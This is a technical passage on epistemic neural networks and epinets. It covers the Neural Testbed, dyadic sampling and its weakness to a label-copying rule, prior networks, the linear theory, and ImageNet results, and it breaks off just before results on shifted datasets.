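On seven of the testbed's two-dimensional problems it did badly. The scores below are KL losses scaled so that giving both classes equal probability scores 1, and lower is better:

| Method | Scaled KL loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.391 ± 0.171 | 0.916 |
| Ensemble | 0.381 ± 0.163 | 0.916 |
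| Laplace, adjusted after training | 0.643 ± 0.064 | 0.915 |
| Laplace, adjusted during training | 0.567 ± 0.064 | 0.916 |

Kristiadi and colleagues called the results preliminary and surprising, since they had expected the method to do at least as well as the plain network it starts from. With seven problems and such wide margins of error, the size of the gap is very uncertain. The cause is also unclear. They converted the normal distributions into class probabilities with the probit approximation, a standard shortcut that is designed for one input at a time and moves probabilities towards 50 percent. This could damage the marginal predictions or discard the dependence between labels, and a single KL score does not distinguish between these two effects. However, they report that other conversion methods gave comparable results.

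The same paper found that the Laplace method worked well for making decisions. In Bayesian optimisation, a search for the best input to a function that takes substantial resources to evaluate, it matched or beat the standard model, a Gaussian process, which predicts a joint normal distribution for the function's values at any set of inputs. In one task, a search over images of 784 pixels, the Gaussian process did about as badly as random search, while the Laplace method found a good image within a few steps. These tasks involved predicting numbers instead of classes, and the comparison was not with a plain network or an ensemble, so the results don't refute the testbed. But a method that scores poorly on the testbed can evidently still make good sequential decisions in a different setting.

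### The claim that joint likelihood adds little

Before the testbed existed, Wang, Sun and Grosse (2020) considered joint log loss as a test in *Beyond Marginal Uncertainty*. They studied regression, where a model predicts a number, and wanted to know how well models estimate the correlation between a function's values at different inputs. They rejected the joint loss because the marginal losses determined it almost entirely in their experiments, and because the points in a random batch were usually so far apart that their values were almost uncorrelated.

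Their alternative, the cross-normalised likelihood, removes the marginal predictions from the comparison. It replaces each model's means and variances with those of a reference model, keeps each original model's correlations, and computes the joint likelihood of the observed values. Each batch consists of five points that are strongly correlated under the reference model. Each model serves once as the reference, and the results are averaged.

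On eight standard regression datasets, a careful, computationally intensive form of MCMC had the best average rank at 1.82, where 0 is best and 6 is worst. Ensembles came next at 1.91. Bayes by backprop was at 4.36 and dropout was last at 4.73, although dropout did well on marginal likelihood. Wang and colleagues also tested the measure on synthetic data where they could compute the true correlations, and it agreed well with them.

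Osband and colleagues replied that measuring joint likelihoods directly can provide information beyond the marginals, and their table of testbed results supports this. The marginal losses of the seven methods differ by at most 0.008 nats, which could account for a difference of at most 0.08 nats over ten labels. Their joint losses differ by up to 0.43 nats, so at least four fifths of that spread must come from something other than the marginal predictions.

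The two findings are compatible. When models' marginal predictions differ widely, those differences can dominate the joint loss. On the testbed, all the methods had nearly the same marginal loss after tuning, so the remaining differences were mostly in the dependence between labels. Cross-normalisation removes marginal differences by construction. MCMC ranks first in both tests, and dropout and Bayes by backprop rank poorly. Ordinary ensembles came second in regression but barely beat a single network on the testbed. This discrepancy may be due to the different tasks, or to the testbed's very small training sets, where Osband and colleagues found prior networks most useful.

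Kirsch and colleagues explain the difficulty with random batches through the total correlation, which is the sum of a model's marginal losses on a batch minus its joint loss. In the testbed it is about 0.27 nats for MCMC and for the ensemble with prior networks. In a typical image dataset it is close to zero for random batches, because curators aim for variety and knowing the label of one picture rarely helps much in predicting the label of another. On this point Osband and colleagues came to agree with Wang and colleagues.

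### Why random inputs stop working in many dimensions

Osband and colleagues prove this with a bag of coins of unknown bias. One flip helps predict another only if both come from the same coin. If a batch has ten flips and the bag has 10,000 coins, the chance of drawing any coin twice is 0.45 percent. A predictor that treats all flips as independent therefore does almost as well as the ideal one. Its expected loss is only about 0.0003 nats higher, on a total of 6.93. For a batch of τ flips, they show that the extra loss is at most of the order of τ³ divided by the number of coins.

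When inputs have many dimensions, learning the label of one random input gives very little information about the label of another. A linear classifier without noise, for example, labels an input according to which side of an unknown plane it lies on. In two dimensions, learning one label lowers the expected loss on another by 0.19 nats. In 100 dimensions, two random inputs are nearly at right angles, so the reduction is only 0.002 nats. Over a batch of ten labels, the reductions total roughly 0.09 nats out of 6.93, which sampling error easily hides.

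Larger batches would help in principle. In experiments with logistic regression, a noisy linear classifier, Osband and colleagues compared the ideal predictor with an uninformed one that gives every label a probability of one half. With five or more input dimensions, the ideal predictor's loss was still more than half the uninformed predictor's, even at a batch size of τ = 10,000.

Estimation error probably explains part of this failure. Without noise, a plane through the origin can divide 100 random points in ten dimensions in only about 4 trillion ways. The ideal predictor's joint loss is then at most 29 nats, compared with 69 for the uninformed predictor, so their exact scores would differ by more than a factor of two at τ = 100. But a sampled model reproduces all 100 labels so rarely that the 10,000 samples used in these experiments would hardly ever include one that does. A joint loss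 on random inputs can therefore be informative in theory but impossible to compute by averaging over sampled models.

### Dyadic sampling

To remedy this, Osband and colleagues propose repeating inputs on purpose. Dyadic sampling picks two inputs at random, called anchor points, and fills a batch of ten by drawing repeatedly from them with equal probability. Most batches then have several copies of each. In the noise-free linear example, the ideal predictor has a loss of about 0.69 nats on the first label of each anchor point and zero on the copies, for a total of 1.39 nats, while the uninformed predictor's total is still 6.93. The number of input dimensions makes almost no difference.

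Repeating a single input is not enough to detect a predictor that ignores its inputs and treats every label as a flip of the same coin with unknown bias. In the bag-of-coins problem, this predictor gets the best possible score on batches made from a single input, although it is useless for choosing between coins. It scores worse on batches made from two anchor points, because it assigns high probability to their labels agreeing and they often differ.

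Osband and colleagues tested these schemes on logistic regression with τ = 10. Independent random inputs could not distinguish the ideal predictor from the uninformed one in more than 100 dimensions. Batches made from a single input could not distinguish the ideal predictor from one that made the single-coin mistake. Dyadic batches distinguished all three predictors at every number of dimensions tested.

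They then extended the Neural Testbed to 10 and 100 input dimensions. At 100 dimensions with random batches, the methods' joint losses were statistically indistinguishable, as were their marginal losses. With dyadic batches, the joint losses differed clearly, and the methods ranked in much the same order as in the two-dimensional table. The advantage of adding prior networks to an ensemble, which had seemed to vanish in higher dimensions, reappeared. It was greatest when there was little training data relative to the number of input dimensions.

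Stopping at two anchor points has some justification. A Gaussian process is fully determined by its means and the covariances between pairs of inputs, so a model that predicts every pair correctly also predicts larger batches correctly. This guarantee does not extend to neural networks. Osband and colleagues call the method a heuristic and acknowledge that someone could design a predictor that does very well on dyadic batches and very badly on large random ones.

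### A rule that copies labels

Such a predictor is easy to build for most real datasets, because they have only one label per image. When an evaluator repeats an image five times, its label is repeated too, so the five labels are always identical.

Any ordinary classifier can be given the rule that all copies of an image have the same label. For each different image in the batch, the classifier's marginal prediction then sets the probability of the first copy's label, and every other copy gets the same label with probability 1. The joint loss on a dyadic batch is therefore about two marginal losses, one for each anchor point. Without the rule, the same classifier treats the ten labels as independent, and its joint loss is the sum of ten marginal losses. If its average marginal loss is 0.5 nats, the rule lowers its joint loss from 5 nats to 1. A classifier with four times the marginal loss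 could use the rule and have a joint loss of 4 nats, which is still lower than the original classifier's 5 nats without the rule.

The rule adds no information about what the classifier does not know. In terms of the two coins, it assumes that every coin is the fixed one. It still qualifies as an epistemic neural network, because the random index can select one label for each image, in proportion to the marginal probabilities, and keep that label for all the copies.

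The rule is also close to the best possible strategy on this benchmark. If labels never vary, an ideal predictor also predicts that copies of an image will share a label, and the label of one random image provides little information about the label of another. For a given quality of marginal prediction, the lowest achievable dyadic loss is therefore about twice the marginal loss, which the rule already achieves. A model can improve its score by assigning a higher probability to copies agreeing, whether or not it can identify which of its uncertainties more training data would reduce. Young's point about specifying the source of the extra data applies here, because observing the label of the same image would resolve the uncertainty about it, but more training images might not.

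The Neural Testbed avoids this weakness because it draws a fresh label for each copy. When the labels are noisy, copies of the same input sometimes get different labels, which gives the copying rule an infinite loss. The artificial problems include both kinds of coin, but the image datasets have only the fixed kind.

Osband and colleagues argue that using fixed labels is reasonable because a plain network reaches high accuracy on these datasets, which it could not do if the labels were largely random. This is a fair reason to treat most of the labels as settled, but it also means that the datasets contain few cases that could test whether a model recognises real ambiguity.

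Results on real data are evidence that the methods compared were not simply benefiting from this loophole. The same seven methods were also run on ten real datasets, from a table of 120 iris flowers to the 50,000 small photographs of CIFAR-10. After tuning, no method was significantly better than the plain network on marginal loss, but their dyadic losses differed greatly. Across methods, the correlation between dyadic loss on real data and on the testbed was 0.94, with an interval from 0.86 to 0.99. Methods that did well on real data, where labels are fixed, generally also did well on the testbed, where copying would be penalised. None of the seven has a built-in rule for recognising repeats. The correlation supports using the score to compare these methods, but it doesn't rule out the loophole for a model designed or tuned specifically to lower the dyadic loss on images.

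### What augmentation changes

In their work on epistemic neural networks, Osband and colleagues acknowledge that a "cheating" agent could exploit repeated images. They address this with augmented dyadic sampling, in which the evaluator randomly crops and flips each copy, so the copies need not be identical, but keeps the original's label. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, this raised all the joint losses but left the comparison between methods much the same.

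Augmentation defeats a rule that looks for exact duplicates, but not one that looks for near duplicates. Image classifiers usually give similar internal features to different crops of the same photograph, and their developers often train them to do so. A rule that assigns the same label to inputs with similar features could still have a joint loss of little more than two marginal losses, as long as it grouped the ten crops correctly. With only two random photographs in each batch, this should seldom be difficult.

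The augmented score requires somewhat more than the basic one, because recognising that two different crops show the same thing is a modest form of generalisation. But the labels are still fixed, so neither score penalises a model that treats all uncertainty as removable. The similar rankings under the two schemes could mean that the basic score was sound, or that both schemes reward the same behaviour. An evaluator could test which is true by using images that several people have labelled independently, so that some copies carry conflicting labels. It would also help to report the copying rule's score next to the plain network's, since on fixed labels a model has to beat both before its joint loss suggests anything beyond the expectation that copies agree.

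### Testing whether a model can learn from new labels

Kirsch and colleagues object to dyadic sampling for a different reason: a dyadic batch tests how a model adapts to new labels on only two inputs. They would rather test whether new labels improve predictions on other inputs, and they propose two ways to do it.

Active learning is one such test. The model chooses which examples to have labelled from a pool that contains duplicates or allows repeated choices. A model with poor joint predictions will not account for the fact that a second copy adds nothing, so it may keep choosing the same uninformative example or do no better than random selection. This test is closer to real use than a dyadic batch, but the result also depends on the rule for choosing examples and on how well the model learns from them. Wang and colleagues addressed that problem in their tests by letting different models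 choose the examples while a single fixed model made the final predictions.

The copying rule would pass the duplicates part of this test, since it gives a second copy of an image no value. But it would rank different images only by how uncertain their marginal predictions are, because it treats each label as removing all uncertainty about its image. It would therefore waste labels on ambiguous images, as a plain network does.

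The other proposal is the comparison that they tried on handwritten digits, between updating a network through its joint predictions and retraining it on the same new examples. The most demanding version uses examples selected to be informative, since these should change the predictions most. The sequence selected for the digits was informative enough for a network to reach 90 percent accuracy from 70 examples. The changes in marginal log loss after five more examples, in nats, followed the same pattern as the changes in accuracy:

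| Sequence of examples | Updating through joint predictions | Retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen to be informative | +0.16 | −0.062 |
| Chosen at random | 0.00 | −0.075 |

One likely reason for the failure on informative examples is the sampling problem that also affects the joint loss. Perhaps few or none of the 10,000 dropout variants predicted the new labels well for the right reasons.

Unlike dyadic batches, this comparison exposes the copying rule. Under the rule, five new labels change only the predictions for those five images, so the loss on the rest of the test set stays the same, whereas retraining lowers it. Dropout did even worse on the informative sequence, so a model can do badly on this test by learning the wrong thing as well as by learning nothing.

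The test requires retraining a network at every step, which takes a lot of compute for large models. The retrained network is also only a practical reference point, since its predictions may be far from those of perfect reasoning. Dyadic sampling needs neither retraining nor a reference model, so it is practical at the scale of ImageNet.

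## How an epinet works

An ENN consists of a function f(x, z) with trainable parameters and a reference distribution P_Z that supplies the epistemic index z. For any one value of z, the network gives every input a set of class probabilities, just as a conventional network would, so each index represents one hypothesis about how inputs relate to labels. Osband and colleagues define the ENN's joint prediction as

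P(y₁, …, y_τ) = ∫ P_Z(dz) ∏ₜ softmax(f(xₜ, z))_{yₜ}

The softmax function converts the network's raw outputs, called logits, into probabilities that add up to 1. The product is inside the integral, so all τ labels share one z, just as they share a particle in an ensemble's joint prediction.

Many older methods fit this definition. *Fine-Tuning Language Models via Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Asghari and colleagues, 2022) points out that an ensemble of K particles is an ENN in which z is a whole number from 1 to K that selects a particle. A conventional network is an ENN that ignores z.

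### A network with two hypotheses

In a simple example, a single input has two possible labels, 0 and 1. The logit for label 1 is 2z, where z is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The probability of label 1 is then 1/(1 + e^−2) = 0.881 when z is +1 and 0.119 when z is −1.

| Outcome | z = +1 | z = −1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label: 1 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.5 |
| Two labels: 1, 1 | 0.776 | 0.014 | 0.395 |
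| Two labels: 1, 0 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Two labels: 0, 1 | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Two labels: 0, 0 | 0.014 | 0.776 | 0.395 |

The marginal prediction is 50 percent, but the probability that both labels are 1 is 0.395, compared with 0.25 for a fair coin and 0.5 for the fixed coin. If the first label is 1, the probability that the second is also 1 rises to 0.395/0.5 = 0.79, because the observed label makes z = +1 more likely without changing any weights.

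A long run of 1s would raise the prediction towards 0.881 but never beyond it. The network models the remaining 12 percent as chance, so its prediction for this input includes both kinds of uncertainty. A logit of zero for both indices would reproduce the fair coin, and a logit equal to a very large multiple of z would come close to the fixed coin.

### Bayesian networks as a special case

A Bayesian neural network can be rewritten as an ENN by expressing its weights as functions of a random index. For example, a weight that has a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s can be written as m + sz, where the index z has a standard normal distribution. The first half of Osband and colleagues' Theorem 3 states that this is possible for any distribution over the weights.

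The second half states that the reverse fails, and a small counterexample proves it. The base network θx outputs zero at x = 0 for any weight θ. The ENN θx + θ″z outputs θ″z at x = 0, which varies with the index z, and no distribution over θ can reproduce this variation.

The theorem is only about what a given base network can express. A slightly larger base network, θx + b, could make the same predictions with a normal distribution over b, so the result does not put ENNs outside Bayesian reasoning or show that they predict better. It means that a designer can represent uncertainty by adding to a network, as an epinet does on a larger scale, without working out a distribution over the network's own weights.

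### The parts of an epinet

With an epinet attached, the full network computes

f(x, z) = μ(x) + σ^L(φ(x), z) + σ^P(φ(x), z)

1. The base network produces its usual logits, μ(x), which do not depend on z.
2. The epinet reads the features φ(x), which are values from inside the base network, typically its last hidden layer. It reads them through a "stop-gradient", which means that training treats them as constants and does not adjust the base network to provide the epinet with different features.
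3. The learnable part, σ^L, combines the features with z. Its output is close to zero at first and changes during training.
4. The prior network, σ^P, also depends on z, but its random weights never change.
5. The network adds the three outputs and applies the softmax function.

The learnable part is a small multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network of fully connected layers. It outputs a table with one row for each component of z and one column for each class. The epinet multiplies each row by the matching component of z and adds up the rows. The toy example is the simplest case, with a table whose only entry is 2. The MLP takes both z and the features as input, so the table can change with z. If it did not, the logits would change only in proportion to z, and the epinet could not represent more complicated variation.

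For ImageNet, Osband and colleagues used 30 index components and an MLP with one hidden layer of 50 units. With 1,000 classes, the table has 30,000 entries, so the last layer alone has 1.5 million weights. The epinet is still much smaller than a second copy of ResNet-50, which has about 25 million weights and is the smallest base network used in *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (Lu, Osband and colleagues, 2022). That paper describes both parts of the epinet as several orders of magnitude smaller than the base network, which overstates the difference for ResNet-50.

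The prior network for ImageNet had two components. One had the same structure as the learnable part, and the other was a set of 30 small convolutional networks, one for each component of z, that read the image directly. Epinets for language models have been simpler. *Enhancing BERT Fine-Tuning for Sentiment Analysis in Lower-Resourced Languages* (2025) describes one for BERT in which the learnable part and the prior network each have one hidden layer and read only BERT's final features.

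Whether variation with z represents epistemic uncertainty depends on the prior network and the training. The epinet's structure alone does not guarantee it. Osband and colleagues note that an existing method for handling noisy labels, which is an aleatoric problem, can take the form of an epinet.

### Why a fixed random network helps

Prior networks come from earlier work on ensembles, *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018). Each particle in the ensemble has a trainable network and a prior network, and training fits their sum to the data.

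Suppose we train two particles on one example with a target value of 1. Their prior networks output 2 and −1, so the trainable networks have to learn corrections of −1 and 2. Both particles then predict 1. For a very different input, the prior networks output −1 and 3. The training example doesn't require the trainable networks to cancel these values, so the two predictions will generally differ. They are −1 and 3 if the corrections have faded to zero there, or −2 and 5 if the corrections carry over unchanged. For inputs close to the training example, the corrections are still nearly right, so the predictions differ only slightly.

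The same effect appears in random network distillation, where a trainable network learns to copy a fixed random one on the training inputs. Its remaining error on a new input measures how novel that input is. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that half the squared error equals, on average, the variance of an ordinary ensemble's predictions. The proof requires infinitely wide networks, so it only suggests why the method works for real ones.

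Other sources of disagreement are less dependable. Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues (2022) point out in *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* that in linear regression, particles that differ only in their starting weights all reach the same solution. Neural networks keep some differences, but the scores of ensembles with and without prior networks suggest that these differences are often too small. Training each particle on a different sample of the data does not help if all the labels seen so far are the same, because every particle may then predict that label everywhere. With dropout, the spread does not depend on the amount of data in the right way. Osband and colleagues proved that it stays the same when every training example is repeated many times.

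Osband and colleagues also considered pulling each particle's weights towards random values instead of adding a random function to its output. The two methods are equivalent in linear regression but not in deep networks. In one test, an agent had to find the only rewarding sequence of N left or right moves among 2^N possibilities, with N up to 60. Ensembles of 20 particles solved the long versions only when a random prior network was added to each particle's output. They think this is likely because penalizing a large network's weights does little to control its outputs.

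### Training with an ordinary loss

An epinet replaces the separate particles with one network that has to work for every index. Each training step is ordinary gradient descent with one addition, the random indices:

1. Pick a random batch of training examples.
2. Draw a few indices from the reference distribution.
3. Compute the log loss for every combination of an example and an index.
4. Adjust the trainable weights to reduce the total, plus a small penalty on large weights.

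The loss is the marginal log loss, −ln softmax(f(x, z))_y, for one label and one index at a time. It never rewards disagreement between indices. For a label of 1, the toy network's loss is 0.127 nats when z = +1 and 2.127 nats when z = −1, an average of 1.127. A network that predicted 50 percent for every z would have a loss of 0.693. Training therefore removes variation between indices wherever there are data to fit, and the variation that remains elsewhere comes mainly from the prior network.

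The base network can be trained together with the epinet or beforehand. On the Neural Testbed, Osband and colleagues trained both together, using an index with eight components and sampling eight indices per step. For ImageNet, they took ResNets already trained for 90 passes through the data, froze their weights, and trained only the epinet for nine more passes, with five indices per step.

### One pass for many samples

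A joint prediction may need 1,000 sampled indices, and running the whole model for each one would be impractical. The index z enters only through the epinet, so the base network's logits and features are the same for every z. The model computes them once per input and reruns only the epinet for each index.

On ImageNet, the last layers of the learnable part and the matching prior network together take about 3 million multiplications per index, or 3 billion for 1,000 indices, compared with about 4 billion for one pass of ResNet-50. This agrees with Osband and colleagues' estimate that the epinet accounts for less than half of the total computation. The convolutional prior networks add little because they don't read z and so run only once per image.

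### How a marginal loss can give the right joint prediction

Osband and colleagues prove in Theorem 4 that this training can give exactly the right joint predictions in the limit. The proof assumes that the data come from a linear model with normally distributed noise, every part of the epinet is linear, and the loss is the squared error. It also assumes that training adds to each label a small random amount that depends on z. Under these conditions, as the number of index components grows, the distribution of the network's predictions over z approaches the one exact Bayesian reasoning would give.

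As a one-dimensional example, suppose that y = νx plus noise of variance 1, where the unknown slope ν has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1. There are three observations, all at x = 1. In Bayesian regression, the prior and the three observations each contribute 1 to the precision (the inverse of the variance), so the posterior for ν has precision 4, variance 0.25 and mean (y₁ + y₂ + y₃)/4.

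The linear epinet predicts (ζ + z·η + z·P₀)x. Here ζ is the base network's slope, η is a trainable vector, and P₀ is a random vector of length 1 that serves as the prior network. Each example i also has its own fixed random vector cᵢ of length 1, and training replaces the label yᵢ with yᵢ + cᵢ·z. Every index thus has a slightly different version of the data to fit. Averaged over z, the training loss splits into two separate sums:

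Σ(ζ − yᵢ)² + ζ²  and  Σ|η + P₀ − cᵢ|² + |η|²

The first is smallest when ζ = (y₁ + y₂ + y₃)/4, which is the exact mean. The second is smallest when

η + P₀ = (c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + P₀)/4

The variance of the predicted slope over z is the squared length of this vector. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other, so the squared length of the sum of four of them is about 4. Dividing by 4² gives about 0.25, as expected.

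The loss treats each label separately, but each index has its own slope, fitted to its own altered dataset. The spread of these slopes matches the uncertainty about the true slope given the data. The joint prediction is correct because all labels predicted with the same index share the same slope.

With few index components, the random vectors are not close to right angles and the variance depends on how they happen to fall. In this example, its standard deviation around 0.25 is about 0.31 divided by the square root of the number of components:

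| Index components | 1 | 8 | 30 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the variance of 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

### When labels are noisy

Adding noise to the labels is a form of bootstrapping, which means fitting a model to many randomly altered versions of a dataset. Without the noise, the best vector in this example is P₀/4 and the variance is 1/16, a quarter of the correct value.

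A stronger prior network can make up for this. Doubling P₀ would give the right variance for three observations, but 99 observations would require ten times the original P₀. Dwaracherla and colleagues prove that no single scale works when some things are much better known than others. For example, if one slope is observed three times and an unrelated slope 99 times, the correct variances are 0.25 and 0.01, but by their formula the best single scale gives 3.25 and 0.0052. The first is larger than the variance of 1 before any data, and the second is about half what it should be. Uneven noise causes the same problem, since one clean label can be as informative as many noisy ones.

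Adding a number to a class label makes no sense, so for classification Osband and colleagues suggest leaving out some of the examples instead. The network trains on example i with index z only if cᵢ·z exceeds a threshold, set so that each index omits a chosen fraction of the data. The same index always omits the same examples, so each index corresponds to one fixed subset of the data.

Dwaracherla and colleagues tested this idea on ensembles that already had prior networks. On the testbed, omitting examples brought no further improvement when they tuned settings separately for each problem, but it helped when all problems had to share one setting. When they then made the noise uneven by changing a quarter of the training labels in one class, omitting examples significantly improved the joint predictions but not the marginal ones.

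The results on CIFAR-10 photographs were similar. With the original labels, omitting examples did not help, and omitting half of them made both kinds of prediction worse. When the researchers gave wrong labels to a quarter of the images in five of the ten classes, ensembles with prior networks were hardly better than those without. With these wrong labels, omitting 10 or 25 percent of the examples clearly improved the joint predictions. Prior networks may therefore not be enough where label quality varies, as it often does when people disagree about the right label.

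Osband and colleagues did not use bootstrapping for ImageNet, on the grounds that identical images almost always have the same label. This is reasonable for ImageNet, but it means the standard image epinet is trained without bootstrapping, which the proof of Theorem 4 uses.

### What the theory leaves open for deep networks

The ImageNet epinet also differs from the theorem's in that it is not linear, uses log loss instead of squared error, and has 30 index components instead of a number that grows without limit. Osband and colleagues call the theorem a sanity check. It shows that a marginal loss can produce good joint predictions, but not how good they will be in a particular deep network.

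*Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) gives the closest result for nonlinear networks. It covers networks so wide that training hardly changes their internal features, which makes them behave like linear models. In the limit of infinite width and with squared error, each particle's predictions become an exact sample from a Bayesian posterior if a specific random function, calculated from the network's gradients at its starting weights, is added to the particle. An ordinary random prior network does not match this function, and the resulting ensemble is more confident than the exact posterior.

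He and colleagues acknowledge that they did not analyse networks of finite width, and an epinet with 50 hidden units is far from the infinite-width case. Their result also concerns ensembles, in which each member has its own trainable network to cancel its prior. An epinet has to cancel the prior for all indices with one small network, and if that network lacks the capacity, some variation will remain even on familiar inputs. No theorem establishes how much, so the evidence for deep epinets has to come from tests.

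### Where the design can break

The designer has to choose the scale of the prior network by hand. If it is too small, every index gives nearly the same prediction, and if it is too large, the random outputs outweigh what the network has learned. Osband and colleagues found that both extremes worsened joint predictions on the testbed, and that ImageNet performance fell quickly when the scale was too large. Dwaracherla and colleagues found that the exact scale mattered fairly little for ensembles as long as it was roughly right, but the right scale varies. They used 30 in one CIFAR-10 experiment and 3 in another.

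The scale can be tuned on held-out data, but dyadic batches with fixed labels reward a model for predicting that copies of an input share a label. For ten copies of one image, changing the toy network's logit from 2z to 4z leaves the marginal prediction at 50 percent but lowers the joint loss from 1.96 to 0.87 nats. Tuning therefore favours a larger scale until the marginal predictions start to get worse. Osband and colleagues report that magnifying the logits after training improved the ImageNet scores, with the largest gain in joint loss. This would be expected if the test rewards extra variation, though better marginal predictions may also have contributed.

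The number of index components limits how many independent uncertainties a model can represent. If the logits change in proportion to z, 30 components allow only 30 independent patterns of variation across all inputs. Such a model could not represent 31 coins whose biases were unknown and unrelated. Including z in the MLP's input relaxes this limit, but the index is still only 30 numbers. More components improved the joint loss on both the testbed and ImageNet, but they require a larger epinet because its output table has a row for each component.

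The epinet's most serious weakness is its reliance on the base network's features. A classifier learns to discard details that do not help distinguish its classes. If an unfamiliar input has the same features as a familiar one, an epinet that uses only those features gives both the same output for every index. Any uncertainty that training removes for the familiar input is therefore also removed for the unfamiliar one. The epinets for BERT have this limitation.

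The convolutional prior networks for ImageNet avoid part of the problem by taking the image itself as input. But if two training images have the same features and the prior networks give them different outputs, a learnable part that receives only the features can't cancel both. Some variation then remains however much data there is, so the model's predictions stay uncertain even when the data has settled the answer.

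Although the ImageNet epinet reads the raw image, Lu and colleagues found that its confidence hardly distinguished images of its training classes from images of other things. They suggested that it needed a stronger prior. Lost features are one possible explanation. Another is that random convolutional networks vary too little between ordinary photographs and strange ones, in which case a larger epinet of the same design would not help.

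## How well epinets predict, in familiar and shifted data

Osband and colleagues tested the epinet on the Neural Testbed and on photographs. In both, adding an epinet hardly changed a network's marginal predictions but greatly improved its joint predictions. They published most of these results as plots without printed values, so readers can only estimate the gains. Later tests on unfamiliar images, some by other groups, found much smaller benefits on other measures.

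### Small networks on artificial problems

Osband and colleagues ran the epinet on an extended testbed of 180 problems. The problems varied in input dimensions (2, 10 or 100), training examples per dimension (between 1 and 1,000) and noise (three levels), with five random versions of each combination. The base network had two hidden layers of 50 units. The epinet's learnable part had two hidden layers of 15 units and an index of eight components, and its prior consisted of eight tiny random networks.

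With two input dimensions, this epinet adds about 1,900 weights to the base network's 2,800, while an ensemble of 100 particles has 280,000. All the methods had similar marginal losses, but the epinet had a much lower joint loss than the ensemble.

An ordinary ensemble is a weak baseline on the testbed. Osband and colleagues also call the epinet's results "still compelling" against ensembles with prior networks when the methods are compared on both computation and loss.

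The testbed suits this epinet in several ways. The epinet's features include the input, so it still has access to information that the base network has discarded. Its prior networks are smaller but similar to the random networks that generate the labels. The researchers also adjusted the prior scale and the penalty on large weights roughly to the amount of data and the noise level of each problem. Outside a simulation, they would not be given the noise level.

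They then varied one setting at a time. Adding index components lowered both the marginal and the joint loss. Reducing the prior scale also improved marginal predictions, but reducing it too far made joint predictions worse. A developer who tuned the scale on marginal loss alone would therefore tend to remove the variation that joint predictions need. Wider prior networks helped up to a point. The number of hidden layers in the learnable part had little effect, and so did their width once it was large enough.

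### A hundred ResNets against one

For ImageNet, Osband and colleagues froze pretrained ResNets of 50, 101, 152 and 200 layers and gave each one an epinet with the 30-component design described earlier. They compared these models mainly with the same ResNets without epinets and with ensembles of 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 separately trained ResNet-50s. Every model predicted dyadic batches of ten labels.

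Adding an epinet barely changed classification error or marginal loss, which lie around 21 to 23 percent and 0.80 to 0.90 nats in Osband and colleagues' plots. In the plot of joint loss, which has marks at 4, 5 and 7 nats, the ResNets with epinets did far better than the plain ResNets or the ensemble of 100. That ensemble has about 2.5 billion weights, whereas a ResNet-50 with its epinet has fewer than 50 million.

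The joint loss also depends on the number of sampled indices. The main results use 1,000 per prediction. In a separate test of 10 to 3,000 indices, even a small number gave a lower joint loss than the plain ResNet, and the loss was still falling beyond 1,000. Extra samples did not improve the marginal predictions.

In the abstract of the conference version, Osband and colleagues claim more than these experiments show. They write that epinets outperform ensembles of "hundreds or more particles", but the largest ensemble they tested had 100. More importantly, the ImageNet ensembles had no prior networks, which had made a great difference to ensembles on the testbed. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from the epinet's design and how much from having a prior network. Comparing the epinet with an ensemble of ten ResNets with prior networks would have been more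 informative than using 100 without them.

Osband and colleagues also tried four methods from a public collection of uncertainty benchmarks. They tuned each one to minimise joint loss while keeping its marginal loss no higher than the published figure.

| Method | How it works | Joint loss on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| MIMO | One network learns to act as several, with several inputs and outputs | No gain beyond that from better marginal predictions |
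| Dropout | Ten passes, each with different random parts switched off | Noticeably better than a plain ResNet, worse than an ensemble of similar running cost |
| SNGP | A Gaussian process replaces the last layer, and the layers below roughly preserve distances | Worse than an ensemble of 10 |
| Heteroscedastic | Random noise on the logits, with a size learned for each image | Close to an ensemble of 100 |

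None of these methods matched the epinet. The heteroscedastic method came closest, which casts a little doubt on the benchmark, because that method was designed to model noisy labels, an aleatoric problem. The method can be expressed as an epinet, so its success may mean that the two approaches have more in common than their purposes suggest. It may also mean that random variation from any source improves scores on dyadic batches with fixed labels.

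The ablation results on ImageNet partly matched those on the testbed. More index components again lowered the joint loss, but this time they did not reliably improve the marginal predictions. A second hidden layer made both losses worse, though the researchers suspected that more tuning would fix this. A stronger penalty on large weights improved the joint loss and slightly worsened the marginal one. The number of indices sampled at each training step had little effect.

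The results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes, followed the same pattern. The researchers compared ResNets of 18 to 110 layers, ensembles of up to 100 ResNet-18s, and epinets with 20 index components. The epinets had a very large advantage in joint loss but no particular advantage in classification error or marginal loss.

### How much of the possible gain the epinet achieves

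A plain ResNet with a marginal loss of 0.80 to 0.90 nats should have a joint loss of about 8 to 9 nats on a batch of ten labels. If the same ResNet followed the rule that copies of an image always share a label, its joint loss would be about 1.6 to 1.8 nats, less than half the lowest value marked on the ImageNet plot. Unless the epinet's results lie far below the marked values, it achieves only part of the gain that this trivial rule would give.

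This comparison partly favours the epinet, because its score should be much closer to the rule's if it had simply learned to treat every label as fixed. But ImageNet's labels are fixed, so the epinet must give too little probability to copies of an image having the same label. It beats the ensembles by a wide margin, although all of them are still far from the best achievable score.

### Difficult photographs

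The test images in these experiments come from the same collection as the training images. Lu and colleagues, a team that included most of the epinet's designers, took the finished ImageNet models and tested them, without retraining, on three collections that differ from the training data:

- ImageNet-A contains photographs of familiar classes, selected because a ResNet-50 gets them wrong.
- ImageNet-C contains ordinary test images with 16 types of artificial corruption, each at five levels of severity.
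- ImageNet-O contains photographs of things that belong to none of the 1,000 training classes.

For ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O, the models chose among only 200 of the classes, picked so that any confusion between them would be a serious mistake. The largest ensemble in this study had 30 ResNet-50s. Compared with their own base ResNets, the epinets performed as follows:

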